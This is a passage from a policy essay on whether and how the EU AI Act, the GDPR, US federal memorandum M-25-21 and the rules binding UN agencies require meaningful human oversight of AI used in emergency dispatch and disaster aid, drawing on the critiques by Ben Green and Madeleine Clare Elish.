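The derogation postpones the assessment, but human oversight is still required. The regulator can authorize a system only if it concludes that the system meets the technical requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14. The agency also keeps its own duties under Article 26, so if it rushed a triage tool into service after an earthquake, it would still need trained people with the authority to override the tool. But until the regulator ruled, there might be no outside check that the agency had such people. If the regulator refused authorization, discarding the tool's results would do little to help a patient whose ambulance had already gone elsewhere.

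The derogation may save less time than it seems to, because for most uses listed in Annex III, including dispatch and public benefits, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body.

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list by 16 months:

| Date | What applies |
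|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the act, including the emergency derogation |
| December 2, 2027 | Oversight duties for systems on the Annex III list, such as dispatch software |
| August 2, 2028 | Oversight duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A public dispatch center that installs a system in November 2027 will have until August 2030 to comply, unless the provider significantly changes the design before then. The provider can keep selling identical units under the same grace period. A private ambulance company with an older system might never have to comply if the design stays the same.

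All deployers already have a duty to promote AI literacy, but the July amendments weakened it. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. Article 26's stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained will not apply until December 2027.

Lawmakers attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared. In the meantime, organizations can use guidance such as the Article 14 handbook from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

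### One dispatcher with less than a minute per call

Between 5 and 6 p.m. on the day of the Valencia flood, the emergency line took about 41 calls a minute. At one minute per call, 41 people would have had to answer without a pause. Suppose a European dispatch center faces a similar hour in 2031. Its software flags calls that sound life-threatening, and a dispatcher has 50 seconds per call.

The center could probably meet the formal requirements without giving her more time. The provider would have to supply the error rates, a clear display, a quick way to reject a flag and a way to switch the software off. The center would have to train her, give her the authority to disagree, monitor the software and keep the logs. An inspector who found all this in order might approve the center even if she accepted every flag because she had no time to question any.

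A stricter inspector could rely on the word "effectively." If the dispatcher cannot read a flag, compare it with what the caller is saying and reject it within 50 seconds, she is not overseeing the system effectively, regardless of what is written in the manual. The requirement of "necessary support" also supports this interpretation, since authority to disagree is of little use without time to exercise it. This seems the better reading of the act, but regulators have not yet applied it.

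Better records would help settle such a case. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, distinguishes documents showing that oversight occurred from evidence of how it was carried out for a particular decision. That evidence includes what the person saw, the confidence score, and which version of the model produced the recommendation. For the dispatcher, it should also include how long the flag was on her screen and how many callers were waiting.

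These records would show whether she had a fair chance to catch an error, but not how good she and her colleagues are at catching them. The center could test that by replaying old calls at the pace of a busy night, with errors planted in the software's output. If the output was wrong for 40 of 200 calls and the dispatchers caught 30 of the errors, their catch rate (*r* in the review-step formula) would be about 75 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 60 to 86. If they also overrode 8 of the 160 correct outputs, *s* would be 5 percent. The center should plant missed emergencies as well as false flags, and replay similar calls without the software to see whether it helps. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires such a test.

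### When software decides about a person alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so it already covers many systems that the AI Act will not apply to until 2027 or later. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone disaster aid would normally have such an effect, and leaving a caller at the back of an ambulance queue might too. Sending an alert to every phone in a valley probably would not, because it does not single out a person.

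Article 22 of the GDPR allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Saving a life is not one of them, although the GDPR elsewhere accepts a person's vital interests as a reason to process data. A city that wanted software to dispatch ambulances without human involvement would therefore need a law permitting it, because callers can hardly give explicit consent during an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. The rules are stricter when the decision uses health data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 but kept the same three exceptions.

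An organization cannot avoid the article just by having someone click "approve." European data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, a requirement much like the EDPS's test of meaningful oversight. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score produced by a company can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a poverty score could be the decision if aid officials nearly always followed it.

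### US federal policy and its waivers

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Its main rules for the government's own AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for decisions on federal benefits or for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, which in US policy includes emergency services.

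Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. They must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. If a system does not comply, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system by finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to the budget office and publishes a summary. A waiver can remove the human oversight itself, which the European derogation cannot do. Removing it is defensible for something like an earthquake alert, but much harder to defend for an aid list that officials have weeks to check.

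The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reports its uses of AI in the public inventory of its parent department, Homeland Security. The inventory includes a tool that uses aerial images to assess building damage. It lists what FEMA uses AI for, but not how often FEMA's analysts correct the results. The memorandum does not bind state and local governments, which run most 911 centers and order most evacuations. In Seattle, for example, city and state law govern the fire department's use of AI on medical calls.

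### What binds UN agencies

A 1946 convention makes the United Nations immune from legal process unless it waives that immunity, and a similar treaty covers specialized agencies such as FAO. If a UN agency's algorithm wrongly left someone off an aid list, that person therefore could not normally sue the agency under the GDPR or the AI Act. The convention requires the UN to provide some other way to settle private disputes, but this protection can be weak in practice. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims argued that the UN had lost its immunity by giving them no way to claim compensation, but a US appeals court upheld the immunity in 2016.

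UN agencies must follow their own policies, including the UN's data and AI principles, and the terms they agree with donors and host governments. Donors could require an independent complaints office before paying for an automated aid program. The companies and charities that work with the UN generally lack its legal immunity, so a European firm that sells software to a UN agency may still have duties as a provider.

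### Whether oversight rules protect people or the system

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies ask for, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The policies then make flawed algorithms look acceptable, he argues, because officials can point to a human safeguard that does not work. For example, a government might be unwilling to let a doubtful model choose aid recipients alone, but willing to use it if an official signs the list.

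*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines what happens to people in that official's position after an accident. It compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Elish draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both accidents stressed the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had given the operators confusing information and limited control.

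The dispatcher with 50 seconds per call is in this position. If she follows a wrong flag, her employer can say that she had the authority to reject it, and if she rejects a correct one, the log will show that the software was right. Article 14 could make her position worse, because it gives her powers that she can later be accused of not using.

Elish's argument applies only where the person had little real control. The officials in Valencia had the legal authority to send an alert and had a text ready for 93 minutes, so they can reasonably be asked what they did with that time. Green's first argument also has exceptions. Researchers caught the invalid damage labels at Dekle Beach, for example, but they had built the model, and few agencies can staff a review with the people who built the model they use.

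### Making the institution responsible

Rather than let algorithms run alone, Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned before adopting it. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. The European rules meet part of this standard because they require public bodies to describe their oversight in advance. The US memorandum requires tests before deployment, but an agency could test the software thoroughly without testing the people who supervise it.

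The main objection to requiring proof is that it takes time, and people may go without a useful tool while they wait. The Copenhagen trial ran for 16 months and still could not rule out a modest benefit or a small harm. Agencies also rarely have to prove that their existing methods work, so a fair test would compare the new system with current practice. An agency could start with a limited trial that ends on a fixed date unless the results justify continuing. Proof is easiest to get for emergency calls because they arrive every day. For a great earthquake, an agency would have to rely on replayed recordings and exercises.

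Time and staff are harder to provide. In an hour like Valencia's, adding 30 seconds of review to each one-minute call would raise the number of people needed from 41 to 61. Most centers could not find 20 extra dispatchers during a flood. They could decide beforehand which calls get a full review when the queue passes a certain length, and let the software's ranking stand for the rest. For those remaining calls, the center should acknowledge that the software is deciding, get any legal authority this requires, and test the software to the standard it would set for a system without human review.

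Such a plan would also address much of Elish's concern. If a manager has signed the rule that suspends review above a certain queue length, an investigator can ask the manager why she chose that length and what the tests had shown. The dispatcher would be responsible only for the calls she had time to judge.
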